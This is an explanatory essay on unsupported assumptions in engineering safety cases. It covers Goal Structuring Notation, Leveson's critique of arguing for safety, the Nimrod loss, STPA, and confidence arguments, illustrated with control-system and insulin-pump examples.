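# Unsupported assumptions in safety arguments: the critique, the proposed remedies, and frontier AI safety cases

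## How assumptions and context enter a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about any critical property, such as security. The organisation that builds or operates the system normally writes the case, and a regulator or other approving body decides whether to accept it. *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a University of York case study of the influence of the university's own research, lists the nuclear, defence, railway, automotive, medical device and process industries as fields where safety cases are a key part of regulation. More recently, researchers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable AI models.

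A safety case rests on premises. Its author supports most of them with tests, analyses and design documents, but leaves some unsupported. Critics argue that the usual notations make it easy to include decisive premises without supporting them. How well this criticism holds depends first on what the notations allow.

What a safety argument needs to spell out also depends on who is reading it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a group of British safety engineers, maintains the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used notation. The intended readers of the current edition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), include engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities. The group warns that reviewers will usually know less about the system than the author does, and that authors tend to skip steps in the reasoning that look obvious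 to them. It adds that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and then devote their comments to presentation. Reviewers are therefore less able than the author to notice a premise the author left out.

### The elements of the notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, when safety cases were almost entirely narrative text. A GSN diagram, or "goal structure", runs from the main claim at the top to evidence at the bottom. The notation has six core elements.

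| Element | Symbol | What it holds | What may support it from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Goals, strategies, solutions |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how lower goals support a higher one | Goals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Nothing; the branch ends here |
| Context | Rounded box | A reference or a statement | Nothing |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsubstantiated on purpose | Nothing |
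| Justification | Oval marked J | A statement of rationale | Nothing |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. SupportedBy arrows run downwards from a goal to whatever supports it, and InContextOf arrows run sideways from a goal or strategy to a context element, an assumption or a justification. In the core notation, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group does not permit a SupportedBy arrow to leave a context element or an assumption, and the last column of the table follows from this rule. An author who wants to defend an assumption has to rewrite it as a goal or use an extension to the notation, such as a separate confidence argument.

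According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an assumption in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) "presents an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) uses the same wording. GSN marks unfinished work with a hollow diamond under a goal that the author has left undeveloped. An assumption has no diamond because the rules of the notation define it as complete as it stands.

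A context element "presents a contextual artefact", which can be "a reference to contextual information, or a statement". This definition is loose enough to cover both the title of a design document and a full sentence about the system. A context element defines or limits the scope of a claim, and it can limit the scope too much, as in the standard's example from a reviewer of a system that is safe "on Tuesdays". A justification, by contrast, explains why the author chose a claim or an approach and does not change what the claim means.

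When an author attaches a context element or assumption to a goal, it also applies to the entire argument supporting that goal, and the author need not repeat it. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, traces this rule of inheritance to Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, one of the first specifications of GSN. In Kelly's example, an argument over all identified hazards refers to a hazard log, and every goal and solution beneath it is then in the context of that log. The rule does not apply to justifications. It greatly reduces clutter, but a goal on page nine of a large diagram may depend on a document that appears only on page one, with nothing on page nine to alert the reader.

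The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has the three kinds of node in its name but no context element. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, on ASEMS Online, presents GSN and claim trees as two similar ways of explaining how evidence supports a top-level claim. A CAE argument still depends on the premises that a GSN author would put in a context element, but they have to go into the wording of a claim, the text that explains an argument node, or a further claim.

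### The control-system example

The standard's introductory example is an argument that an industrial control system is safe. The top goal, G1, is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Two context elements are attached to G1, C1 ("Operating Role and Context") and C2 ("Control System Definition").

Two goals support G1. One of them, G2, is the claim that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. The other, G3, concerns the software, which the developers are supposed to have built to a safety integrity level (a graded standard of rigour) appropriate to the hazards. Strategy S1 then divides G2 by arguing over each identified hazard in turn:

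- G4: hazard H1 has been eliminated. The evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design.
- G5: the probability of hazard H2 occurring is below 10⁻⁶ per year.
- G6: the probability of hazard H3 occurring is below 10⁻³ per year. A fault tree analysis, which works out how component failures could combine to cause a hazard, supplies the figures.

Another context element, C4, refers to the hazard analysis that produced the list. The one assumption about hazards, A1, is that "All hazards have been identified".

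Suppose A1 is false because the analysts missed a fourth hazard, H4. After a brief loss of power, a relay closes and restarts the machine while someone is reaching into it. Formal verification has still eliminated H1, and the fault tree still gives correct figures for H2 and H3. The software claim, G3, holds because H4 lies in the wiring. G2 is also true because it covers only *identified* hazards. Every subclaim in the diagram is therefore true, even though the system is not acceptably safe.

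A little arithmetic shows how much weight the assumption bears. Write U for the event that some unidentified hazard occurs in a given year. Then

P(some hazard occurs) ≤ P(H1) + P(H2) + P(H3) + P(U) < 0 + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ + P(U).

The evidence limits the sum of the first three terms to 0.001001. Only A1 sets the last term to zero. If H4 occurs about once in ten years, P(U) is roughly 0.1, about a hundred times the total that the verification and fault tree work has bounded. Halving the failure rates of H2 and H3 would make almost no difference.

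An assumption like A1 can also end up below the step that depends on it. In a smaller diagram, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group attaches a nearly identical statement, that all credible hazards have been identified, to a strategy. If A1 likewise belongs to S1, then by the rule of inheritance it covers the argument that results from S1, which is G4 to G6 and everything beneath them. But A1 is needed one step higher, where the argument moves from "all identified hazards are dealt with" to "the system is safe", so a reader checking what that step depends on has to look further down the diagram.

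C2 raises a different difficulty. The fault tree describes the control system as defined, so if a contractor has since replaced a valve with a cheaper model, the numbers may not apply to the system in operation. Graydon finds that C2 can be read either as a claim that the definition matches the real system or only as a statement of which system is under discussion.

### Warrants, and two kinds of step

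The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) strongly influenced the early development of GSN, called the connection between the boxes a warrant. A warrant justifies the step from the grounds, which are the facts an arguer appeals to, to the claim.

The review guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example of how a warrant can fail. A vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, and therefore the driver is breaking the speed limit. The unstated warrant is something like "anyone who drives at 80 mph is over the limit". If the vehicle is on a private road, the conclusion no longer follows, but checking the speed would not reveal the problem because the grounds are still true.

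In GSN, a strategy describes the step from lower goals to a higher one, but it does not quite hold the warrant for that step. The group's guidance is that an author should be able to delete every strategy without affecting the logic. Authors may also leave out strategies where the step looks obvious, although "logically, there is always a strategy underlying the argument's construction". The step relies on a warrant whether or not the diagram shows it.

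How much a warrant must justify depends on whether the step is deductive or inductive. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive step but only make the conclusion of an inductive step more probable, and the diagram looks the same in both cases. The move from G2 and G3 to G1 is inductive, as H4 showed. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group regards assurance arguments as generally inductive and advises reviewers not to pursue "an unattainable deductive argument". Its formal definition of support is harder to reconcile with this view, because it requires the author to assert that the truth of the supporting goals is "sufficient to establish" the truth of the parent. Perhaps the group means that the author asserts sufficiency and the reviewer decides how far to believe it.

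An author can often turn an inductive step into a deductive one by adding the missing condition as a premise. For example, "The vehicle is travelling at 80 mph on a public road where the limit is 70" entails that the driver is breaking the limit. The doubt remains, but it is now about a premise, so a reader can see it and ask for evidence about the road. Side-claims in Assurance 2.0, a stricter method, work on this principle. Assumption A1 is only half of such a conversion, because the author has written the condition down but has not treated it as a premise that needs evidence.

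### Three ways a premise goes unsupported

The critique concerns premises that the conclusion depends on but the argument does not support. An author may declare such a premise as an assumption, imply it by referring to context, or never write it down. These three cases call for different kinds of scrutiny, and critics do not always distinguish them.

A declared assumption has its own symbol, so a reviewer who doubts it can identify it and demand an argument. But the notation doesn't limit how much of an argument can rest on assumptions. The author decides whether to assume a statement or argue for it, and the standard's own examples treat similar statements differently. In one example, the statement that all relevant hazards are identified appears to be an ordinary supporting goal, which needs evidence. In a template for software arguments, the statement that all system hazards have been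 correctly identified is an assumption, while a closely related statement, that the ways the software may contribute to each hazard are completely identified, gets a separate confidence argument. The standard doesn't explain the difference.

Context references are harder to check. The guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses a factory press as a running example. The strategy is to address "all identified operating hazards", and a context element points to the list. The list leads to three goals, which address the risk of the plunger trapping an operator's hands, the drive machinery trapping the hands, and the drive machinery trapping the upper body. The argument includes no assumption or goal that the list is complete, so a reader who wonders about electric shock has to look up the list and has no claim to dispute. The guidance on joining separately written arguments describes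 a similar problem. One argument needs a property to hold seven days a week. The argument meant to support it is sound, but its context restricts it to operations from Monday to Friday, so the join fails even though each diagram may be in order.

The group does tell authors not to hide evidence in context. In its example, a goal claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per year. Attaching the system's fault tree to this goal as context is an error, because the fault tree is evidence and belongs in a solution. If the author attaches the statement "System has no common mode failures" as context, the group recommends making it an assumption instead. The relabelling makes the premise easier to find but gives it no more support, even though it may be the premise that matters most. Suppose the system has two redundant channels, each of which fails with probability 10⁻³ in a year. The probability that both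 fail is 10⁻⁶ only if the failures are independent. If one in a hundred of a channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both channels, the probability of losing both is at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the claimed rate.

Unwritten premises are the hardest to find because a reviewer has nothing to look at. Some are hidden in strategies. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats putting a claim in a strategy as a common mistake, because the claim, often "merely implied", stays "undeveloped, and unacknowledged, in the argument". Other premises come with the evidence. The group recommends that authors check back down a finished structure, and expects them to find, for example, that a fault tree needed a competent analyst or that someone had to demonstrate the absence of common causes.

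The control-system example has several more unstated assumptions. It does not rule out that H2 and H3 could occur together and do more harm than either would alone. No box contains the premise that dealing with each hazard separately makes the system acceptably safe. The group accepts that authors may leave the word "safe" undefined at the top of the argument because the supporting argument gives it its meaning, but readers must then decide whether that meaning is the right one. A reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the domain to catch such omissions. The group describes the search for contrary evidence as one of the most difficult parts of the work because it has no natural end.

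## Leveson's objection: arguing for safety hides weak premises

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, traces the problem to the task of arguing for safety. When a regulator asks engineers to argue that a system is safe, they look for reasons to think it is and have little cause to examine closely the premises behind those reasons. A clearer diagram of the argument would not change this, because they would still be trying to show that the system is safe.

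Leveson uses "safety case" more narrowly than many engineers do. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. She distinguished this from a record of work done in a reply to Les Chambers on a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson, 2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). Chambers had written the safety case for a control system on an underground railway. His document set out what the safety plan had promised, what the project then did, and the evidence. Leveson answered that everyone writes a final report of that kind and that it needs no special name. In the same discussion, Squair (2014) similarly distinguished reporting what the engineers found and did from arguing that the system is safe "because X". Leveson opposes arguments of this sort, such as a GSN diagram with "Control System is acceptably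 safe to operate" at the top.

### The argument from confirmation bias

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about 2011, Leveson claims that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether or not it is, and can always produce evidence for it. For example, a dangerous machine works properly on most days, and each of those days can be used as evidence in the safety case. She also cites confirmation bias, which she defines as people's tendency to focus on evidence, and interpret it, in a way that confirms the goal they have set for themselves. Engineers who set out to prove a system safe will focus on the evidence that it is safe and build their argument from that. She concludes that regulators should not certify safety on the basis of an argument for it.

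A little probability shows how much depends on her opening claim. Suppose a regulator believes, before reading anything, that nine systems in ten are safe. After receiving a convincing argument, the regulator should update as follows:

odds that the system is safe = 9 × P(convincing argument | safe) / P(convincing argument | unsafe).

If authors can produce a convincing argument for any system at all, both probabilities are 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the regulator has learned nothing. If reviewers stop half of the arguments for unsafe systems and none of the arguments for safe ones, the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If they stop nine in ten of the arguments for unsafe systems, the odds rise to 90 to 1, or about 99%. So Leveson's conclusion follows only if reviewers rarely stop arguments for unsafe systems, and much of the dispute about her work is about how good review can be.

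The psychologist Peter Wason ran the classic experiment on confirmation bias in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which Wason said fit the rule. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. Participants could have discovered their mistake only by trying a triple they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3. Engineers who check three listed hazards are in a similar position, because every check can succeed without revealing a fourth hazard that isn't on the list.

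Wason's participants were solving a puzzle alone, though, while engineers on a safety project have training, colleagues and procedures. In her slides, Leveson judges that most of the argument-based safety cases she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and writes that researchers have shown an untainted safety case to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. An experiment could not show that it is impossible, but supporters of the method take the worry seriously too. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, describe objections to safety cases as plausible and concede that there is little empirical evidence of their benefits.

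Some engineers on the mailing list doubted that bias was the right diagnosis. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepts that under a safety case regime people may conclude too readily that "this system is acceptably safe", but he wants to reserve the term "confirmation bias" for its original use. His point about the term is fair, because an author who defends a system as a barrister defends a client may know exactly where the weak premises are and leave them out, and warning that author about bias would not help. Leveson's complaint still holds, since the weak premise goes unexamined either way. Ladkin also argues that assessors face the same psychological pressures whether or not the documents they review form a safety case. That may well be true, but Leveson's argument is mainly about the people who choose what goes into the documents.

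White (2014), who has written several safety cases, accepts in the same exchange that an author sets out to argue that the system is safe, but replies that the author can still claim only what the evidence supports. This discipline is useful, but it applies only to claims that have evidence attached. In the control-system example, every such claim matched its evidence, and hazard H4 was still missed.

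### Assumptions in Leveson's own work

Leveson's writing about assumptions is mostly about engineering. She says software-related accidents usually result from flawed requirements, including incomplete or wrong assumptions about how the controlled system operates or what the computer has to do. Software can be highly reliable, meet its specification exactly and still be unsafe. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the jolt of the landing legs unfolding triggered the touchdown sensors, so the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. No component had broken, but the designers had assumed that a signal from those sensors meant the spacecraft had landed.

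People make this kind of assumption before anyone writes a safety argument. The claim that the lander's software met its requirements would have been true, and a GSN diagram would probably have included the requirements document as context.

Leveson makes the same complaint about the methods of safety engineering. Users of older techniques attribute accidents to component failures and assume that more reliable components make a safer system. Leveson thinks this no longer holds for systems full of software, because software couples components in unexpected ways. This coupling violates the independence assumptions behind failure calculations, such as multiplying the failure rates of two redundant channels.

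Numerical goals are also difficult to prove. In another message to the mailing list, Leveson gives the example of an aviation standard under which certain equipment may supply undetected wrong information about its own data less than once in 1,000 flight hours. She asks how anyone could prove that this probability will hold. Part of the answer is statistical. About 3,000 flight hours without an error would support the figure with 95% confidence, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. But this works only if future flights resemble the tested ones, with the same routes, weather, software version and crew habits, and more testing of the same sort cannot show that they will.

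Leveson does not discuss GSN's symbols for assumptions and context in the slides or the messages. Ladkin brings her argument closer to them by restating it as a worry about belief in long arguments full of stated and unstated assumptions. He adds that an argument "full of holes" does not prove the system unsafe. Leveson's account of bias also suggests that an author who wants to reach the conclusion has a reason to put the most doubtful premise where GSN does not require support. This is an inference from her argument, and showing how often authors do it would require a study of real safety cases.

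### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the few years before the fire, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

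Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. A service record supports that belief only if the aircraft and its use stay the same, and the RAF had added air-to-air refuelling during that time. Because people had already concluded that the aircraft was safe, the hazard work became a formality. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, listed as hazard H73, was among those the company had not properly assessed.

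The sign-off did not catch this. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team signed off the work, and QinetiQ supported the decision without scrutinising the work properly. The project team later classed H73 as tolerable. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

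Leveson relies heavily on this accident. In her slides she writes that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* also presents safety cases as a major contributor to the loss, and uses Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. That description fits the accident, but the claim about responsibility goes too far. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, Haddon-Cave held that a safety case prepared "with proper skill, care and attention" would have prevented the loss. He wanted to keep the documents and rename them "risk cases".

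Haddon-Cave was closer to Leveson on the notation. He warned that a GSN argument whose top goal declares the aircraft acceptably safe could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But H73 only partly fits her account. Analysts had found the hazard, and a close reading of the hazard log would have shown that it was still open. The people responsible failed to follow it up because they already believed the aircraft was safe. Nimrod is good evidence that this belief can lead people to neglect a hazard that has already been found. It is weaker evidence that a structured argument concealed the danger, or that a better method of finding hazards would have saved the crew.

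### Hazard analysis in place of argument

Leveson wants engineers to ask how the system could cause harm. Her method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is based on a view of accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a computer, a person or an organisation, sends commands to the process below it, receives feedback and acts on its model of that process's state. Accidents happen when the model no longer matches the real state and the controller therefore acts wrongly.

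The analyst starts by drawing the control structure and then takes two steps, as Leveson describes them:

1. Identify the constraints on behaviour that the system and its parts must enforce to prevent accidents. In practice, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon.
2. Identify the scenarios in which the system could violate those constraints. The contents list of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* shows that this step includes the degradation of controls over time.

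In the control-system example, an analyst considering the command "start the machine" would ask when starting is dangerous. An obvious answer is "when someone is reaching into it". The analyst would then look for every way the machine could start in that state, including a relay that closes when power returns, which is hazard H4. The fault trees in the safety argument could not reveal H4 because each began from a hazard already on the list.

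Leveson describes a study of a US missile defence system in which the analysts found so many scenarios for accidental launch that the agency delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the causes were missing cases in the software or obscure timing problems. In a comparison of STPA and fault tree analysis on a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station, she sorts the causes into those that both methods found and those that only STPA found.

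Leveson is not the ideal person to judge a method she invented. The missile study's success may also be due partly to the analysts' independence. Leveson describes the work as a "non-advocate" assessment, which suggests that they had no stake in a favourable result, and outsiders using a different method might also have found many problems. Neither study compared a project that wrote a safety argument with one that did not.

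STPA has premises as well. The analyst decides which losses matter, which controllers belong in the diagram and where the system ends. If the maintenance contractor is missing from the control structure, the analysis will not cover the contractor's commands. STPA is also compatible with safety arguments, and researchers have worked out how to represent its steps as claims and evidence within a GSN argument. An author who does this has better grounds for writing "all hazards have been identified", but the claim still needs checking.

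### Leading indicators built on assumptions

Leveson has a separate proposal for assumptions that nobody can settle before the system goes into use. A leading indicator is a warning sign that people can observe before an accident. Her slides mention such indicators of rising risk only briefly, but in work published in 2015 she tied them to the assumptions behind a design. Engineers record each assumption on which safety depends, act to keep it true, and decide in advance what would show that it is weakening and how they would respond. Applied to the industrial control system, the record might look like this:

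| Assumption | Action to keep it true | Sign that it is failing | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed system matches its definition | Engineers approve every replacement part | An order for a valve that is not on the approved list | Recalculate the fault tree before restarting |
| Nobody reaches into the machine after a power cut | Operators lock the power off before clearing a jam | An inspector finds the lock unused | Fit a relay that stays open until someone resets it |
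| All hazards have been identified | Analysts repeat the hazard analysis after each change | A near miss that matches no entry in the hazard log | Stop the machine and extend the log |

A GSN assumption ends a branch of the argument, whereas each row of this table requires someone to keep working on it. This part of Leveson's alternative bears most directly on unsupported premises, and safety case authors could adopt it without giving up their diagrams. It can't help with an assumption that nobody thought to record. It also comes too late for a hazard that gives no warning, since the accident itself may be the first sign that the list was incomplete. A regulator who must decide today whether to allow a system into use cannot wait for the indicators.

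### Prescribed processes and capable regulators

Rae (2014) summarises the mailing-list debate and identifies one scientific disagreement, over whether an explicit safety argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder. Leveson contends that a prescribed process is not subject to this bias, because a developer who has to follow set steps does not choose what to tell the regulator and cannot pass over negative evidence.

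This bias can also operate inside a prescribed process, as Chambers (2014) argues in the same thread. He objects that developers answer a regulator's questions in whatever way makes them look best, and that nobody answers the questions the regulator failed to ask. He had earlier pointed out that the record of a review can look excellent when the review achieved little. The US military standard MIL-STD-882, which Leveson's slides describe at length, requires developers, for example, to identify, track and control hazards throughout a system's life, but it does not specify how, and customers can tailor the list of tasks. An analyst who believes the system is safe still decides which hazards are credible. Prescription does have the real benefit of reducing developers' freedom to leave things out.

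Prescriptive regulation also rests on an assumption. Wilkinson, in a review that shares the title *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011, revised 2014), points out that prescriptive rules imply whoever follows them will be safe. Leveson herself quotes a British defence standard which likewise states that a prescriptive approach depends on the assumption that the prescribed process will generate the required evidence. A developer can follow every rule without writing that assumption down, so a safety argument that records its assumptions in ovals marked A makes premises slightly more visible.

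Peter Wilkinson worked on the British offshore safety case regime after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and was later the main architect of the Australian offshore regulator, so he is defending his own work. He particularly disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil and gas, "have experienced much higher accident rates". He writes that she gives no source for it and that published North Sea data do not support it.

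His objection succeeds, but the data he points to begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show that safety cases reduced accidents either. He acknowledges that major accidents are too rare, and other influences too many, to isolate the effect. Leveson later took much the same view in the 2014 discussion, calling it "dicey at best" to tie a country's accident rates to its way of regulating safety. In the same message she cited the excellent record of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. Wilkinson had already questioned the comparison with submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar boats, while many companies run oil platforms and rigs of widely differing designs.

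Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. He explains that it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes place so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator, and he thinks she gives this safeguard too little attention. In the earlier calculation, a capable regulator lowers the probability that a convincing argument for an unsafe system is accepted. Leveson replies that in the United States it would be hard to find regulators able to evaluate such arguments, and that the government would not pay for enough of them. She quotes the law professor Rena Steinzor, who counted 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Each inspector would have about 60 facilities, each with a safety case of several hundred pages.

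So Wilkinson's reply holds only where a regulator has enough staff and expertise. Even a good regulator can miss a premise that the author never wrote down. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, who raised no effective challenge.

Several of her critics also deny that anyone has to choose between arguing for safety and looking for hazards. Wilkinson notes that Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended both goals and prescriptive rules. He also quotes a review of the British offshore regime which found that preparing a safety case had sometimes led companies to examine their operations systematically for the first time. The review dealt with perceived benefits, so it gives only modest support to the view that having to argue for safety can lead people to look for hazards. Leveson's objection is strongest where the argument replaces the hazard analysis. She says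 that some American companies want this, because they have told her, or she has inferred from the many calls she receives, that a safety case would free them from existing procedures and standards. She has shown a risk of bias in a regime that requires rigorous hazard analysis first and an argument afterwards, but not that the argument makes matters worse.

### Building the challenge into the work

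Hawkins, of the University of York, accepts the charge of confirmation bias and proposes to change how people write safety cases. He thinks the existing notations are adequate. In his method, the developer should treat the top claim as a proposal to test rather than presume it is true. The developer drafts one level of the argument, identifies challenges to it, chooses a response to each and carries out the responses before drafting the next level. These four stages repeat until evidence supports every claim. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and monitoring and updating continue for as long as the system is in use.

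His example is an insulin infusion pump. The draft argument covers the three hazards in the hazard log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Context elements refer to the design document, the user's guide and the log. Hawkins then challenges what these references take for granted:

- The pump as manufactured may differ from the design document. The developer responds with a confidence argument, a second argument about why the document can be trusted.
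- Users may modify the pump. The developers reject this challenge because they see no credible way to do it and their tests show the pump to be tamper-proof.
- Users may not follow the guide. The operators must supply evidence of training and audits once the pump is in use.
- The hazard log may be incomplete. The developer argues for the quality of the process that produced it, and sets up a system for users to report new hazards.
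- Earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions to their materials, which are not in the log. The developer adds the hazard and a new claim that deals with it.

This directly addresses the problem of context references, because someone now has to support the claims that the log is complete and the design document is accurate. The system for reporting new hazards also serves much the same purpose as one of Leveson's leading indicators, so the two authors are closer in practice than their views of safety cases suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly advise developers to guard against confirmation bias by vigorously exploring possible defeaters, or reasons the argument may be wrong.

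But in Hawkins's method the developers challenge themselves. They decide which challenges are significant and when an answer is good enough, and they may be the same people who already believed in the system. For example, the pump team removed the challenge about tampering from the main argument because it believed, with support from tests before release, that nobody could credibly modify the pump. A determined user or a repair shop might see possibilities that the team did not. The most useful challenge, about allergic reactions, came from experience with earlier pumps rather than from studying the diagram. Hawkins keeps independent review partly because outsiders may know of contrary evidence and notice unstated assumptions. He illustrates the method only with this simplified pump, and plans to validate it on more complete examples and with other safety case developers.

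## Confidence arguments and assurance deficits

The second argument Hawkins uses to defend the pump's design document applies an older idea. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed dividing every safety case into two arguments. The safety argument explains why the system is safe, and a separate confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. They call the pair an "assured safety argument". An author can still just write "hazard list" in a context element, but then has to defend the list in the confidence argument.

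### Why they separate the two

Much of the doubt about a safety argument concerns the people and tools behind the evidence. Testers may run the wrong version of the software or skip part of the procedure. The test oracle, which tells them the correct output, may be faulty. Answering these doubts in a single diagram mixes claims about testers with claims about valves and relays. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as common practice and blame it on authors deciding what to include by asking, "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Almost everything passes that test, so authors add material just in case, the diagram grows, and nobody notices when a necessary part is missing.

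Their own strict entry test requires every goal in the safety argument to be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and to have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Test reports and other products of development may appear only as evidence or context. In the control-system example, the claims about hazards H1 to H3 would stay, but the claim that developers built the software to a suitable integrity level would probably have to move out of the safety argument because it describes how people worked.

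Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument makes arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They give no figures, and moving material out of the core argument necessarily makes it smaller. A premise can also be left out of both arguments if each writer expects the other to include it.

### Claim points and deficits

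An author who draws an arrow in GSN asserts that the connection holds. Hawkins and colleagues mark the arrow with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, when a confidence argument supports that assertion.

| Marked arrow | What the author asserts | Example of a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| From a goal to the strategy or goals below it | The lower goals, if true, are enough to establish the higher one | Two tolerable hazards may do serious harm together |
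| From a goal or strategy to context or an assumption | The context is appropriate and trustworthy | The hazard list may describe an earlier model |
| From a goal to evidence | The evidence is appropriate and trustworthy | Testers may not have followed the stress-test procedure |

Context is appropriate if it is the right thing to cite at that point, for this system and this use. It is trustworthy if it is free from flaws, which people usually judge from how it was produced. A hazard list that experts compiled carefully for last year's pump may be trustworthy but inappropriate for this year's. If one analyst wrote a new list for this year's pump from memory, it would be appropriate but not trustworthy. Hawkins and colleagues argue the two separately because defending the integrity of a document or test is generally easier than defending its relevance, and an author given the choice might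 defend only its integrity.

At each claim point, the author then does four things:

1. Give grounds for believing the assertion. These are mostly claims about how people worked, such as how they planned the tests or controlled versions of documents.
2. Identify the assurance deficits, meaning the gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence.
3. Reduce the deficits. The developers can change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup to software they can't fully verify. They can restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument.
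4. Argue that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

Two considerations bear on the fourth step. The first is whether counter-evidence is likely to exist. Suppose a safety argument depends on a piece of code always returning a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The missing analysis is the deficit, and the author has to judge how likely it was to find a loop. Deficits like this give the search for counter-evidence specific places to start. The second consideration is sensitivity, or how much a false assertion would weaken the safety argument.

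The proposal's text lists both considerations, but its template accepts either one alone, which is lenient. In the control-system example, the argument is extremely sensitive to the hazard list. Let p be the probability that the list omits a hazard as frequent as H4, which occurs about once in ten years. This possibility adds roughly 0.1 × p to the yearly probability of a hazardous event, so p must be under 1% to keep the addition below the 0.001 that the evidence allows for H3. Under the template, an author could skip this calculation and judge a missing hazard unlikely.

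Hawkins and colleagues do not try to quantify confidence, and rely on expert judgement to decide when a deficit is tolerable. The effort put into addressing a deficit should reflect the risk it carries, because more evidence can nearly always be gathered and the work has to stop at some point.

### The insulin pump

Their example is an earlier version of the insulin pump that Hawkins later used. The top claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, depends on a strategy of arguing over five credible hazards: the four in his later version, and electric shock. Four context elements refer to the design documentation, the hazard list, the types of patient and environment, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Each has a claim point, and so does the strategy. (Graydon later reworked this argument with a stricter meaning for context.)

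The claim point on the hazard list obliges the author to show that the list is complete and correct, because an omitted hazard could invalidate the whole claim. This is the premise that failed with H4. Hawkins and colleagues state the obligation but do not show how an author would meet it. They work through the design documentation instead, where they find three deficits:

- A commercial word processor may have corrupted the document. They answer that nobody has reported such faults in the product, and that tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway.
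- The author may have cited the wrong version. They list this deficit without showing an answer.
- Patients may have altered their pumps, so that the document no longer matches the device in use. They answer that patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it and raise an alarm.

The answer about tampering is much weaker than the answer about the word processor. An absence of reports is informative only if someone would have reported the tampering. If each case had a 5% chance of reaching the manufacturer, there would be about a 60% chance that ten cases all went unreported (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). From the mid-2010s, some people with diabetes did something close to tampering when they controlled older pumps with home-made software that sent commands over the pump's radio link. The method was still useful in one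 respect, because it replaced an unexplained reference to a document with a written reason that a reviewer could dispute.

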